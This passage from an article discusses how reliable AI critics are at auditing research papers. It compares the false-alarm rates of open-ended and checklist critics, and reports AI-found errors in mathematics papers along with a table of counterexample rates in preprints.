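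An audit without a list can produce many false alarms even if the critic is careful. Suppose each of the 659 papers contains 200 statements that a critic could question, or about 132,000 in total. A critic that wrongly objects to one in 150 would raise about 880 objections even if the papers contained no errors. With a list of nine constraints per paper and the same error rate, it would give about 5,900 verdicts and raise about 40 false alarms.

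CriticAL solves this problem by requiring stronger evidence when it runs more tests. An open-ended critic can't make the same correction because it has no count of the statements it considered and passed over. A fixed list provides that count. It also defines a violation in advance, whereas Torrey and the audit differ on whether a generous reading of the data is an error.

### Objections that come with a proof

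Open-ended critics have done better in mathematics, where a reader can often confirm an objection. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers for *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof misdescribed certain transformations. Castillo-Ramirez had long wondered whether that calculation was right. Five correct flags out of five are compatible with a precision as low as 55%, and the test doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed. But checking each flag took only the time one specialist needed to follow an argument.

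*AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, gives larger numbers. It sorts mathematics preprints by the most serious counterexample an AI check found. Other mathematicians can verify a counterexample because it is a specific case in which a claim fails.

| Finding | 656 preprints from before August 2026 | 137 preprints from August and September 2026 |
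|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the improvement. However, the last row is based on small numbers, about 39 preprints in the earlier group and two in the later one. The improvement may also look larger than it is. If the model that checks a draft and the model that later audits the preprint miss the same errors, authors will mainly remove errors that the audit could have found, and the rest will stay in the paper, uncounted in the table.
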